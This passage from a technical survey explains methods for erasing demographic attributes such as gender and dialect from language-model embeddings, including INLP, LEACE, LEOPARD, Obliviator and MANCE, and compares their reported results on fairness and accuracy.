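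In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B to summarize hospital notes while trying to remove the patient's recorded race from the vector at the last position of the input. Race here is an attribute of the person described, not the author, but the method is the same. To guard against the attacker recognizing patients, they put each patient's records in only one of the training, validation and test sets. With five groups of equal size, chance level was 20%. A linear attacker scored 23.0% without adversarial training and 20.3% with it (95% confidence interval 18.8% to 21.9%). The quality of the summaries hardly changed. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with summaries written by clinicians, went from 14.90 to 14.54.

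The success was narrow. An attacker still identified race 32.2% of the time from the average of the vectors at all positions. Continuing the same training from step 1,200 to step 2,000 brought the leakage of the last vector back to 22.7%, so the researchers used separate validation data to choose when to stop. Increasing λ from 0.02 to 0.5 halved the ROUGE-L score, to 7.24, and the attacker still scored 22.8%. Classifiers also identified race 29.9% of the time from the generated summaries and 29.8% of the time from the clinicians' summaries. What the clinicians chose to report was itself correlated with the patient's recorded race.

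Better attackers and cleaner samples do not solve a more basic problem, which Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) describe in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Suppose an encoder must compress two features, a person's profession and gender, into a single number, and the two are correlated among the cases that are hardest to classify by profession. The encoder could use profession alone or mix in a little gender. In the paper's example, both versions predict profession perfectly and leave a linear classifier at 50% accuracy on gender. But the mixed version separates the professions by a wider margin, so training moves the encoder toward it. The paper proves that, under certain simplifying assumptions, an encoder that still depends on the attribute can always match a clean one in both task accuracy and the attacker's accuracy.

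They therefore propose measuring the decisions instead of the vectors. Their *spuriousness score* looks only at the cases where the usual correlation fails, for instance positive tweets from a group that mostly writes negative ones in the training data. It compares the accuracy A of the classifier on these cases with the accuracy A* of a classifier trained on a single group, which could not have learned the correlation:

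ψ = |1 − A / A*|.

A score of 0 means the classifier does as well as the clean one. The measure does not penalize an attribute that is present in the vector but unused in the decision, whereas a test with an attacker would count that as a failure. Kumar and colleagues used the measure to test adversarial training with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on gender in PAN16 and on dialect in the AAE and SAE tweets. Adversarial training did not lower the score significantly on either, compared with ordinary training. In a separate test, on detecting whether one sentence contradicts another, they began with a classifier that did not use the unwanted feature, the presence of negation words. Adversarial training against that feature made the classifier start to rely on it.

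## What is removed when directions are projected away?

Adversarial training adjusts an encoder against one adversary and cannot guarantee that a new one will fail. Projection methods leave the encoder unchanged and multiply its output vectors by a fixed matrix that removes certain directions. Because this operation is linear, researchers can prove that the result is linearly guarded. How much other information is lost depends on how many directions the matrix removes and which ones.

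### Deleting one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). It starts with a linear classifier for a two-way attribute. The classifier has a weight vector w, and it assigns a text to one group or the other according to the score w·x. The *nullspace* of w is the set of all vectors that score zero. If w has length 1, the closest point to x in the nullspace is

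Px = x − (w·x)w.

If a classifier has weights w = (0.6, 0.8), the text vector x = (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The projection subtracts 2w = (1.2, 1.6) and gives (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Every other vector also scores zero after the projection, so this classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. Each vector moves only along w, and two texts with the same original score stay the same distance apart.

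A different linear classifier may still succeed on the projected vectors, so INLP repeats the step:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the current vectors.
2. Project all the vectors onto its nullspace.
3. Continue until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the largest group.
4. Refit the last layer of the task classifier on the projected vectors, leaving the rest of the network frozen.

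Each round deletes a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, so n rounds remove n dimensions. In experiments on fair classification, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's classifier on texts with a single, randomly chosen task label, for example only the biographies of nurses. They meant this to hide gender among nurses as well as in the dataset as a whole.

### What INLP removed from tweets and biographies

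The first of these experiments used DeepMoji, with sentiment as the main task and dialect as the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small network on top of DeepMoji and applied INLP to its hidden layer. Half the tweets were positive and half were in AAE, but the share of AAE among the positive tweets varied from 50% to 80%. The fairness gap in the table is the difference between the two dialect groups in how often the classifier correctly labelled tweets of a given sentiment.

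| AAE share of positive tweets | Sentiment accuracy | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% → 75% | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% → 74% | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% → 66% | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% → 67% | 0.45 → 0.15 |

With the strongest skew, INLP closed two thirds of the gap but removed half of the task accuracy above chance. Part of that loss is harmless, because dialect had become a shortcut to the label. But the classifier trained on balanced tweets, which had no such shortcut, reached 76%, so INLP probably removed information about sentiment too. At the 80% skew, the gap narrowed a great deal during the first 180 rounds while accuracy hardly fell, and after that both dropped faster. Han and colleagues had improved both accuracy and fairness on similarly skewed tweets with adversarial training, but they found that INLP reduced bias only by lowering performance.

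The second experiment used 393,423 biographies from Bias in Bios, with pronouns and names left in. Here the fairness gap is the root mean square of the gaps between women and men in the 28 occupations.

| Representation | Rounds of INLP | Occupation accuracy | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 |
| FastText word vectors, summed | 150 | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 |
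| BERT, not fine-tuned | 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |

The gap roughly halved for FastText and BERT, but accuracy fell by five to six points. BERT's standard vectors have 768 dimensions, so 300 rounds remove more than a third of the space.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at the words closest to each deleted direction. With FastText, the first direction separated *he* and *his* from *she* and *her*. Later ones had *midwifery*, *cookbooks* and *preschool* at the female end, and one had *1935*, *1955* and *1958* at the male end. With word counts, the words whose influence on the predictions changed most included *mr.* and *ms.*, but also *surgery*, *nursing*, *law* and *psychology*, which a classifier needs to recognise occupations such as surgeon and nurse.

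Damage to the meaning of single words is easiest to see in GloVe, a collection that assigns one fixed vector to each word. After 35 rounds of projection to remove gender, most ordinary words kept their nearest neighbours (*lawyers* was still next to *attorneys*, for example), but first names did not. The neighbours of *amelia* had included *louisa* and *caroline*, and became *earhart*, *fernandina* and *bedelia*. The nearest neighbour of *robert* changed from *richard* to *pattinson*. Along with gender, these vectors lost much of what had marked the words as first names. This damage is not visible in the overall score on SimLex-999, a test that compares distances between vectors with human ratings of similarity, where the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Ravfogel and colleagues were surprised by the improvement and could only guess at the reason, which may be that gender distorts the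 distances between many unrelated words.

### Why one direction is enough

From the many rounds that INLP needed, Ravfogel and colleagues concluded in 2020 that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. That turned out to be a property of the method. Linear guardedness requires only that the groups have equal average vectors, and the difference between two averages is a single vector. For an attribute z that is 1 for a share p of the texts and 0 for the rest, the covariance with the i-th number in the vector is

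Cov(hᵢ, z) = p(1 − p)(E[hᵢ | z = 1] − E[hᵢ | z = 0]).

The covariance between representation and attribute is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average representation, so linear guardedness is equivalent to zero covariance. Deleting one direction achieves this for two groups, and deleting k − 1 directions is enough for k groups.

INLP usually misses that direction because the best classifier, besides comparing averages, uses some numbers in the vector to correct others. In an example adapted from *LEACE*, the first number encodes sentiment, as +1 or −1, and is unrelated to the author's group. The second number equals the first plus 1 for group A and the first minus 1 for group B.

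| Text | Original | INLP, one round | INLP, two rounds | Deleting the difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| A, negative | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| B, positive | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B, negative | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |

A linear classifier can identify the group perfectly by subtracting the first number from the second. INLP therefore deletes the direction (−1, 1), which mixes the two numbers. The groups still differ on average afterwards, so INLP needs a second round, which deletes the only remaining direction and the sentiment with it. The group averages differ only in the second number, so deleting that number alone guards the attribute and leaves the sentiment intact.

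*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this simpler projection on gender in word vectors. One projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. INLP's extra rounds did reduce bias further on a test of stereotyped associations between words.

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, generalised the idea to any number of groups as *spectral attribute removal* (SAL). SAL builds a matrix of the covariances between each number in the vector and each group label. A singular value decomposition of this matrix ranks directions by how strongly they covary with the attribute, and SAL deletes the first few. Finding the projection for the tweet experiment took 0.37 seconds, compared with 100 minutes for INLP. In practice, the researchers had to delete two directions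 for a two-way attribute. Deleting one from GloVe left gender perfectly predictable, and deleting a second reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.2%. According to the formula above, one should be enough, so the first direction probably captured the overall average of the vectors, which researchers normally subtract beforehand.

They also repeated the DeepMoji experiment, but with balanced test tweets, on which relying on dialect does not help.

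| AAE share of positive tweets | Accuracy: before | INLP | SAL | Gap: before | INLP | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 76% | 76% | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 72% | 52% | 72% | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

INLP's gap of 0.01 in the last row is misleading because the classifier was barely more accurate than random guessing, which treats all groups the same. SAL more than halved the gap with no measurable loss of accuracy. When Shao and colleagues gave the methods only 5,000 tweets with dialect labels, INLP's accuracy fell to between 57% and 59% at every level of skew, while SAL's stayed at 71% or more.

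### Searching for the direction

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, arrived at a single direction by a different method. R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute while adjusting which directions a projection deletes to maximise the classifier's loss. This is a form of adversarial training, except that the encoder stays fixed and both the classifier and the projection are linear. The average of two projections is generally not a projection, which makes the search hard for standard optimisation methods. R-LACE therefore allows such averages during the search, which is the "relaxed" part of the name. This gives the problem a convex–concave form, which is much better behaved than adversarial training between neural networks.

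The researchers compared R-LACE with INLP on Bias in Bios, using 300-dimensional compressed vectors from a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned. They also ran a new linear attacker, which the INLP paper had not done on this dataset. Chance level for gender is 53.5%.

| Method | Directions deleted | Attacker's accuracy for gender | Occupation accuracy | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
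| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Removing 100 directions with INLP and one with R-LACE gave the same protection against linear attackers, but INLP lost 7.2 points of occupation accuracy and R-LACE lost 0.3. Nearly all of INLP's loss was therefore unnecessary for hiding gender from a linear classifier. *Shielded Representations* (2023) suggests that INLP loses accuracy on this dataset because every round reduces the number of dimensions, but the choice of directions must matter too, since R-LACE lost only 1.9 points when it removed 100.

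The loss also depended on the encoder. When BERT had been fine-tuned to predict occupations, 100 rounds of INLP lowered its accuracy only from 85.1% to 85.0%. Fine-tuning had presumably made occupation so prominent in the vectors that the gender directions overlapped with it very little. The same study included adversarially trained versions of BERT as a baseline. Their adversaries' accuracy ended close to chance, but new attackers identified gender more than 99% of the time.

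### The smallest edit that works

SAL sets the component it deletes to zero, which is a larger change than guardedness requires. In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose and colleagues derived the map of the form r(x) = Px + b that guards the attribute while minimizing the mean squared distance between x and r(x).

Let Σxz be the matrix of covariances between the vector and the group labels, and Σxx the matrix of covariances among the numbers in the vector itself. Since covariance is linear,

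Cov(Px + b, z) = PΣxz,

and the attribute is linearly guarded exactly when PΣxz = 0. This condition fixes what P has to delete, but leaves open what P puts in its place. If other numbers in the vector are correlated with the deleted component, LEACE can use them to restore the part of it that is unrelated to the attribute. It does so in three steps.

1. Subtract the average vector and multiply by W = Σxx^(−1/2). This is *whitening*: afterwards every direction has a variance of 1, and no two directions at right angles are correlated.
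2. Delete the directions WΣxz by an ordinary right-angled projection. The remaining directions are now uncorrelated with the deleted ones, so they hold nothing from which a linear formula could restore them, and setting them to zero is the best possible choice.
3. Multiply by W⁻¹ and add the average back.

Written as one formula, with Q for the right-angled projection onto the directions WΣxz, this is

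r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − E[x]).

With two groups it simplifies. If d is the difference between the group averages, then

r(x) = x − s(x)d, where s(x) = dᵀΣxx⁻¹(x − E[x]) / (dᵀΣxx⁻¹d).

The number s(x) is a rescaled linear estimate of the author's group. LEACE moves every text parallel to the line that connects the two groups' averages, and the estimate determines how far. In the example with two numbers, the second minus the first gives the group exactly, so LEACE subtracts this difference from the second number. Positive texts become (1, 1) and negative ones (−1, −1). The mean squared change is 1, compared with 2 if the second number is set to zero instead. Belrose and colleagues proved that the same formula minimises the change under every measure of distance that comes from an inner product.

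A smaller edit does not always improve predictions. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, which introduced the related projection SPLICE, proved that projections that delete the same directions give identical predictions once a developer refits a linear task classifier without regularization. The choice between SAL and LEACE matters when the later parts of the model stay unchanged, as when Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer of a language model.

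"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" tested its method by removing gender from frozen BERT vectors of biographies. Afterwards, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close with a similarly small change to the vectors but took about a hundred times as long, and INLP needed much larger changes. With LEACE, the accuracy of occupation prediction fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the fairness gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women dropped from 0.867 to 0.392.

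But when they refitted the occupation classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy recovered only to 78.1% while the gap widened again to 0.158. Two thirds of the improvement in fairness was lost, although gender was no easier to predict from the vectors than before. Equal averages ensure that any linear score is the same on average for women and men across the whole dataset, but not necessarily within an occupation such as surgery or nursing, which is where the fairness gap is measured. The guarantee also doesn't cover choosing the highest of 28 scores, because that step is nonlinear.

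The difference in dimensions removed is even larger for attributes with more than two values. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and a linear classifier could still predict parts of speech better than chance. Belrose and colleagues then measured how well BERT could fill in missing words. Of BERT's twelve layers, INLP did the most harm at the sixth, while LEACE had only a mild effect up to the eighth and its largest effect at the eleventh. A researcher who relied on INLP would have drawn the wrong conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech, because INLP also removed so much other information.

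### Erasing without labels

These methods all require knowing the demographic group of every author in the training data, which developers often don't have or may not be allowed to collect. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces these labels with what people write about themselves. It uses data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users can add an "About Me" text to their profile. The method, H-SAL, turns this text into a vector, calculates its covariance with the vectors of the user's answers, and deletes the 50 directions that covary most. The main task is to predict whether an answer received a high score, where chance is 50%. No user appears in both the training and the test data.

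The table shows some of the results, averaged over BERT and two larger language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each cell gives task accuracy and then the fairness gap in percentage points.

| Site and attribute | No erasure | 50 random directions | SAL with labels | H-SAL without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, country | 67.4%, 11.5 | 67.0%, 10.8 | 66.8%, 3.4 | 65.1%, 2.0 |
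| Mathematics, country | 61.0%, 9.7 | 60.9%, 9.3 | 60.9%, 7.1 | 57.1%, 4.2 |
| English, country | 59.3%, 10.1 | 59.3%, 9.2 | 59.5%, 9.8 | 57.8%, 9.4 |
| Super User, gender | 58.8%, 11.6 | 57.2%, 10.7 | 59.1%, 11.6 | 58.1%, 10.4 |

On the two technical sites in the first two rows, H-SAL narrowed the gap between countries more than SAL did with the true labels, but it also lowered accuracy more. Over all 20 combinations of site and attribute, H-SAL lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points and SAL by at most 1.3. The worst case was country on the mathematics site, where H-SAL removed more than a third of the accuracy above chance. Deleting 50 random directions there lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, so the number of dimensions removed does not explain the loss. A more likely cause is that people's profiles describe their expertise as well as their background. One profile in the paper mentions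 lambda expressions in C#, a programming language. A method that deletes whatever an answer has in common with such a profile will also delete signs of competence.

The gender results are weak. On Super User, H-SAL left a gap of 10.4 points and random deletion left 10.7. The gender labels are also rough, because Shao and colleagues inferred them by matching display names against a list of baby names from England and Wales.

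Clustering is another substitute for labels. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) reports that, on two trilingual Swiss collections, LEACE with automatically found clusters did exactly as well as LEACE with true metadata in both leakage and document retrieval. But those clusters closely matched the unwanted property, and an author's age or gender will seldom dominate a set of vectors enough for this to happen.

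### What a linear guarantee leaves behind

Suppose each vector is a single number. In one group, half the values are −1 and half are +1, while in the other, half are −3 and half are +3. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression cannot tell them apart and LEACE would leave the data unchanged. Yet the rule "absolute value above 2" separates the groups perfectly, and a neural network can learn it with two hidden units, one responding to positive numbers and the other to negative numbers.

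Such differences survive in real vectors. After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe, a linear classifier identified the gender association of words 49.3% of the time, but a network with one hidden layer did so 85.0% of the time. After R-LACE, a similar network and a nonlinear support vector machine both scored above 90%. Shao and colleagues deleted up to 30 directions with SAL, and nonlinear classifiers still succeeded. Deleting more directions therefore removes more dimensions but is a poor defence against nonlinear classifiers.

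Even a linear score can reveal something about group membership, depending on how one measures it. The guarantee covers expected loss but, as He and colleagues point out, not AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a member of one group above a member of the other. If everyone in one group scores 0, and three quarters of the other group score −1 and the rest +3, both groups average 0. But a random member of the second group ranks below a random member of the first 75% of the time.

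Ravfogel and colleagues advise developers to pass linearly guarded vectors only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network. Even then, a second classifier trained on the probabilities that the first assigns to several occupations can recover some of the attribute, because those probabilities are a nonlinear function of the vector.

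## Can every trace be removed, and at what price?

Linear methods such as LEACE fall well short of nonlinear guardedness, where the vectors have the same distribution in every group. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) used LEACE to remove gender from 13 language models' vectors for biographies. A nonlinear attacker still identified gender 74.3% of the time on average, compared with 53.9% by chance.

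Newer methods reduce such attackers' accuracy to within a few points of chance, and the accuracy lost on other tasks has fallen quickly. On BERT's vectors of biographies, methods from 2022 and 2023 lowered accuracy in predicting a person's occupation by 24 to 29 points. The best method from 2026 lowers it by six or seven. It is much less certain that these methods really remove the attribute.

### From averages to whole distributions

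Kernel methods apply linear erasure to a longer list of features, such as the squares and products of the numbers in the vector. In the earlier example, the one-number vectors are ±1 in one group and ±3 in the other, and linear erasure leaves them unchanged. With the square as a second feature, the group averages become (0, 1) and (0, 9), and a projection can delete the second feature. But the original number remains, and squaring it again reveals the group. Akbari and colleagues raise this objection to the kernel versions of SAL and R-LACE, which protect against linear classifiers on the longer list of features but not against nonlinear ones.

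Two later methods, FaRM (2022) and KRaM (2023), use rate-distortion theory, which concerns how many bits it takes to encode a set of vectors to a given precision. They train a network to spread out the vectors within each group.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, went back to projection. Their method, LEOPARD, deletes directions as INLP and SAL do, but chooses them so that the whole distribution of the remaining vectors is as similar as possible across groups. It measures the difference between two groups by the maximum mean discrepancy:

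MMD² = E[k(h₁, h₁′)] + E[k(h₂, h₂′)] − 2E[k(h₁, h₂)].

Here h₁ and h₁′ are the vectors of two texts from the first group, and h₂ and h₂′ are the vectors of two texts from the second. The Gaussian kernel, k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2σ²), measures how similar two vectors are. MMD is large when vectors resemble their own group more than the other, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Matching distributions this way left strong linear differences behind, so the better version of LEOPARD begins with a projection based on LEACE.

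Saillenfest and Lemberger compared this version with FaRM and KRaM on BERT vectors of biographies. Chance accuracy was 53.5% for gender, and always guessing the most common occupation, professor, would be right about 30% of the time.

| Method | Attacker's accuracy for gender | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
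| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |

SAL had deleted up to 30 directions without stopping nonlinear classifiers from recovering the protected attribute. LEOPARD shows that a projection can stop most of them, but it had to delete more than 600 of BERT's 768 dimensions. It did worse at removing dialect from DeepMoji vectors of tweets after further training on sentiment. FaRM and KRaM both lowered the attacker's accuracy at predicting dialect from 88.0% to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. LEOPARD, keeping 15 dimensions, left the attacker at 57.2% and lowered sentiment accuracy by 5.6 points.

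Saillenfest and Lemberger also tested word meaning by erasing gender from GloVe vectors and comparing the similarity of 196 word pairs with human ratings. The correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.64 with LEOPARD, 0.58 with KRaM and 0.57 with FaRM. The pairs have no task labels, so this drop is closer to a loss of comprehension than a drop in occupation accuracy is.

### A measure that covers every kind of dependence

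Two quantities are independent exactly when no function of one covaries with any function of the other. In the example with ±1 and ±3, the number itself doesn't covary with the group, but its square does. Nobody can check every function, and in a finite sample a sufficiently contorted one will covary with the group by accident. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) therefore considers only smooth functions, and adds up the squares of the covariances they can reach. Researchers can estimate it without listing any functions, from n texts taken in pairs:

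HSIC ≈ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ.

Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between the vectors of texts i and j, and Lᵢⱼ is the similarity between their group labels, both after subtracting averages. The sum is large when texts from the same group have unusually similar vectors. With a Gaussian kernel, the true value of HSIC is zero only if the vectors and the attribute are independent, as nonlinear guardedness requires, but an estimate near zero from a limited sample is weaker evidence of independence.

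### Obliviator and the cost of the last few points

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, lowers HSIC in many small rounds. Here, h is the original vector, hᵢ is the vector at the start of round i, z is the attribute and y is the task label. Each round has two steps.

1. A network with 256 hidden units turns hᵢ into a new vector r. Training minimises HSIC(r, z) − a·HSIC(r, h) − b·HSIC(r, hᵢ) − c·HSIC(r, y). The first term removes the attribute, and the others keep r related to the earlier vectors and to the task. Without task labels, the last term drops out.
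2. A matrix calculation finds smooth functions of r that covary strongly with h, hᵢ and y, but not at all with the attribute. Their values become hᵢ₊₁, the input to the next round.

The second step makes useful information easier for the next network to pick up. When the researchers trained a single network without this step, accuracy for both gender and occupation fell at first, then levelled off and began to oscillate before gender accuracy reached chance.

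Obliviator erases information gradually, so Akbari and colleagues could run their ten attackers and a task classifier during the process and plot task accuracy against leakage. They compared it with earlier methods including INLP, FaRM, KRaM and adversarial scrubbing, the form of adversarial training that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had applied to BERT. On versions of BERT fine-tuned for each task, Obliviator brought the attackers close to chance on all three datasets. The best earlier methods left them 12 points above chance for dialect on the mention task, 13 for dialect on the sentiment task and 14 for gender in biographies. With BERT frozen and no task labels, those gaps were 12, 9 and 8 points. Saillenfest and Lemberger had found that KRaM left attackers less than 3 points above chance on frozen BERT, probably in part because their attackers were weaker.

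The last few points of leakage are the hardest to remove. On frozen BERT without task labels, Obliviator took 49 seconds to reduce the attackers' accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 65%. Getting from 60% to chance took another 324 seconds, two thirds of the total.

Obliviator removed dialect from the mention and sentiment vectors with very little loss of task accuracy when it had task labels, but the loss was clearly visible without them. Akbari and colleagues explain that a two-way label accounts for only a small part of what a vector encodes, so a method that only tries to keep the new vector close to the old one may lose the information needed to predict that label. The 28 occupations account for more of the vector's content, and task labels made less difference for occupation when the vectors were frozen.

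A result obtained with task labels, though, is weaker evidence about understanding language than it looks, because training then preserves whatever predicts the label and does little to preserve anything else. In one illustration with fine-tuned BERT, attackers predicted gender with about 60% accuracy and occupation accuracy was still about 85%, but the vector had shrunk from 768 numbers to three. Three numbers can be enough to sort biographies into occupations, but they cannot hold much else of what the biographies say.

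### Skewed samples and stronger models

How much sentiment accuracy is lost to erasure also depends on the sample. Akbari and colleagues repeated the DeepMoji experiment with different shares of AAE among the positive tweets, and used no sentiment labels during erasure. The table gives sentiment accuracy before erasure and at two later stages.

| AAE share of positive tweets | No erasure | Attackers at 65% for dialect | Attackers at 55% for dialect |
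|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

With balanced tweets, removing nearly all the dialect leakage lowered task accuracy by less than one point. With the strongest skew, it lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, or 65% of the accuracy above chance. SAL, which offers only linear protection, caused no measurable loss at the same skew. The researchers attribute the loss to a biased estimate of dependence. In such a sample, sentiment alone predicts dialect 80% of the time, so a method that makes the vectors independent of dialect in the sample must also remove sentiment, even if the two are unrelated in the general population.

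Another experiment used the same biographies and labels and changed only the language model. Erasing gender reduced occupation accuracy about as much with GPT-2 as with BERT, and less with Llama-3.2-1B and a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. With task labels, DeepSeek's occupation accuracy had fallen only mildly by the time gender prediction reached chance. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off reflects dependencies that a particular model learned, "not necessarily an inherent real-world link".

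The correlation between gender and occupation was identical in every run, so it can't explain why BERT lost more than DeepSeek. Some of BERT's loss must come from how BERT encodes gender and occupation, or from how well Obliviator handles that encoding. Part of the loss could still be due to the data, and therefore unavoidable. DeepSeek's vectors also have more than five times as many dimensions as BERT's, which may make it easier to separate gender from occupation regardless of how well the model understands text.

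### Rebuilding everything except the attribute

Obliviator uses HSIC both to remove the attribute and to preserve everything else. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, argue that HSIC is suitable only for removal. HSIC is zero when there is no dependence, but a higher value doesn't always mean more information. Dividing every number in r by a million makes all the vectors nearly identical under the Gaussian kernel, so HSIC drops almost to zero, even though anyone can undo the division. Obliviator prevents this failure by rescaling its vectors, but its measure of what it preserves still depends on the choice of kernel.

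Simai and colleagues preserve information by reconstruction instead. An encoder network e turns the vector h into a code of 512 numbers, r = e(h). A decoder network d then receives the code together with the person's group and tries to rebuild the original vector. Training minimises

E‖h − d(r, z)‖² + λ · HSIC(r, z).

The decoder already receives the author's demographic group, so the code doesn't need to include it. Leaving anything else out of the code increases the reconstruction error. The method needs neither task labels nor an adversary, whose training would have to keep pace with the encoder's.

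The argument for this design is short. The code is a function of the vector, so if it is also independent of the group, the information it holds about the vector is

I(h; r) = H(h | z) − H(h | r, z).

The first term, the uncertainty about the vector for someone who knows only the group, depends on the data and not on the encoder. The second is the uncertainty that remains once that person also has the code, and it is zero if a decoder can rebuild the vector perfectly. A code that is independent of the group and allows perfect reconstruction therefore holds as much information about the vector as any independent code can. Real text may not permit this ideal case, and Simai and colleagues make clear that training on a finite sample need not reach it.

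Their results on biographies are still the best so far. In the table, gender accuracy is the attacker's accuracy after erasure, and chance is 53.7%. For Obliviator, the last column gives a range from the result without task labels to the result with them, at about the same gender accuracy.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy, before → after | Obliviator, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 80.5% → 74% | 56–61% |
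| GPT-2 | about 58% | – → 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | about 57% | 84.8% → 76.3% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63% | 83.4% → 81% | 66–74% |

On BERT, the autoencoder lost 6.5 points, while Obliviator lost about 20 even with task labels. Both methods started from the same vectors and data, so at least two thirds of Obliviator's loss came from the method rather than from the correlation between gender and occupation.

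The Llama result is less impressive than it seems, because the attacker was still more than 9 points above chance. Here too, the last steps towards chance greatly reduce occupation accuracy. After the autoencoder for BERT had made 200 passes through the data, accuracy was 60.4% for gender and 76.3% for occupation. After 500 passes, it was 54.7% for gender and 72.3% for occupation, a total loss of 8.2 points in occupation accuracy from erasure.

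These results only partly support the idea that erasure preserves task accuracy better on more capable models. DeepSeek ended with higher occupation accuracy than BERT, but it also lost more, 8.5 points against 6.5, at nearly the same gender accuracy. Obliviator did worse on DeepSeek in this comparison than in its developers' tests. Even with task labels, it ended about 15 points below the starting accuracy, which is more than a mild loss. Simai and colleagues ran it for at most 15 rounds in their own setup, and researchers seldom tune a rival method as much as their own. They also reported the best of five training runs for each method, so all the figures somewhat overstate typical performance.

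The tweet experiments tried to erase dialect from BERT's vectors. On the mention task, the autoencoder had no task labels but matched a version of Obliviator that did. On sentiment, it kept higher accuracy than Obliviator at low leakage. In a follow-up test with three other kinds of attacker, task accuracy was 69% to 71% for mention, where chance is 50%, and 62% to 67% for sentiment, where chance is about 55%. The attackers in that test identified dialect with 62.4% to 64.1% accuracy, within a point of the 63.1% they would get by always guessing SAE.

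Another experiment suggests that the codes may hold more information than these accuracies indicate. Simai and colleagues decoded every BERT biography as if its subject had the same gender, then trained a new occupation classifier on the decoded vectors. It was right 80.0% of the time, almost the original accuracy. Those vectors depend only on the code, so the code must contain enough information to predict occupation that well. If the autoencoder in this experiment had the same weight λ as the one in the erasure test, most of the information behind the six-point drop in accuracy was still in the code, in a form that the first classifier failed to use. An attacker can likewise fail to use information about gender that is still in the code.

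### Keeping edits close to natural vectors

The codes from the autoencoder and the vectors from Obliviator generally differ in length from the original vectors, so the language model can't use them in place of the originals. MANCE edits the original vectors directly. Avitan and colleagues assume that the vectors of real texts occupy only a small, curved region of the available space. An edit that leaves this region produces a vector unlike that of any real text, and they expect it to damage other information. MANCE therefore moves each vector only in directions in which its neighbours also vary.

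1. A neural network predicts the attribute from the current vectors. For each vector, the method computes the gradient, the direction in which this prediction changes fastest. It trains a new network every eight rounds, because each edit can expose clues that the old one didn't use.
2. The method finds the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited vectors, and the main directions in which those neighbours differ from one another.
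3. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along these directions, with more weight on those in which the neighbours vary most. Rescaling the result to length 1 gives a direction u.
4. It changes the vector h to h − λ(u·h)u, choosing λ for each text so that the vector moves by no more than a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.

If λ were 1, the last step would delete the component along u, as INLP does. But λ averaged about 29, so the average edit reverses that component and enlarges it. MANCE therefore works more by moving vectors within their neighbourhood until the classifier fails than by deleting directions.

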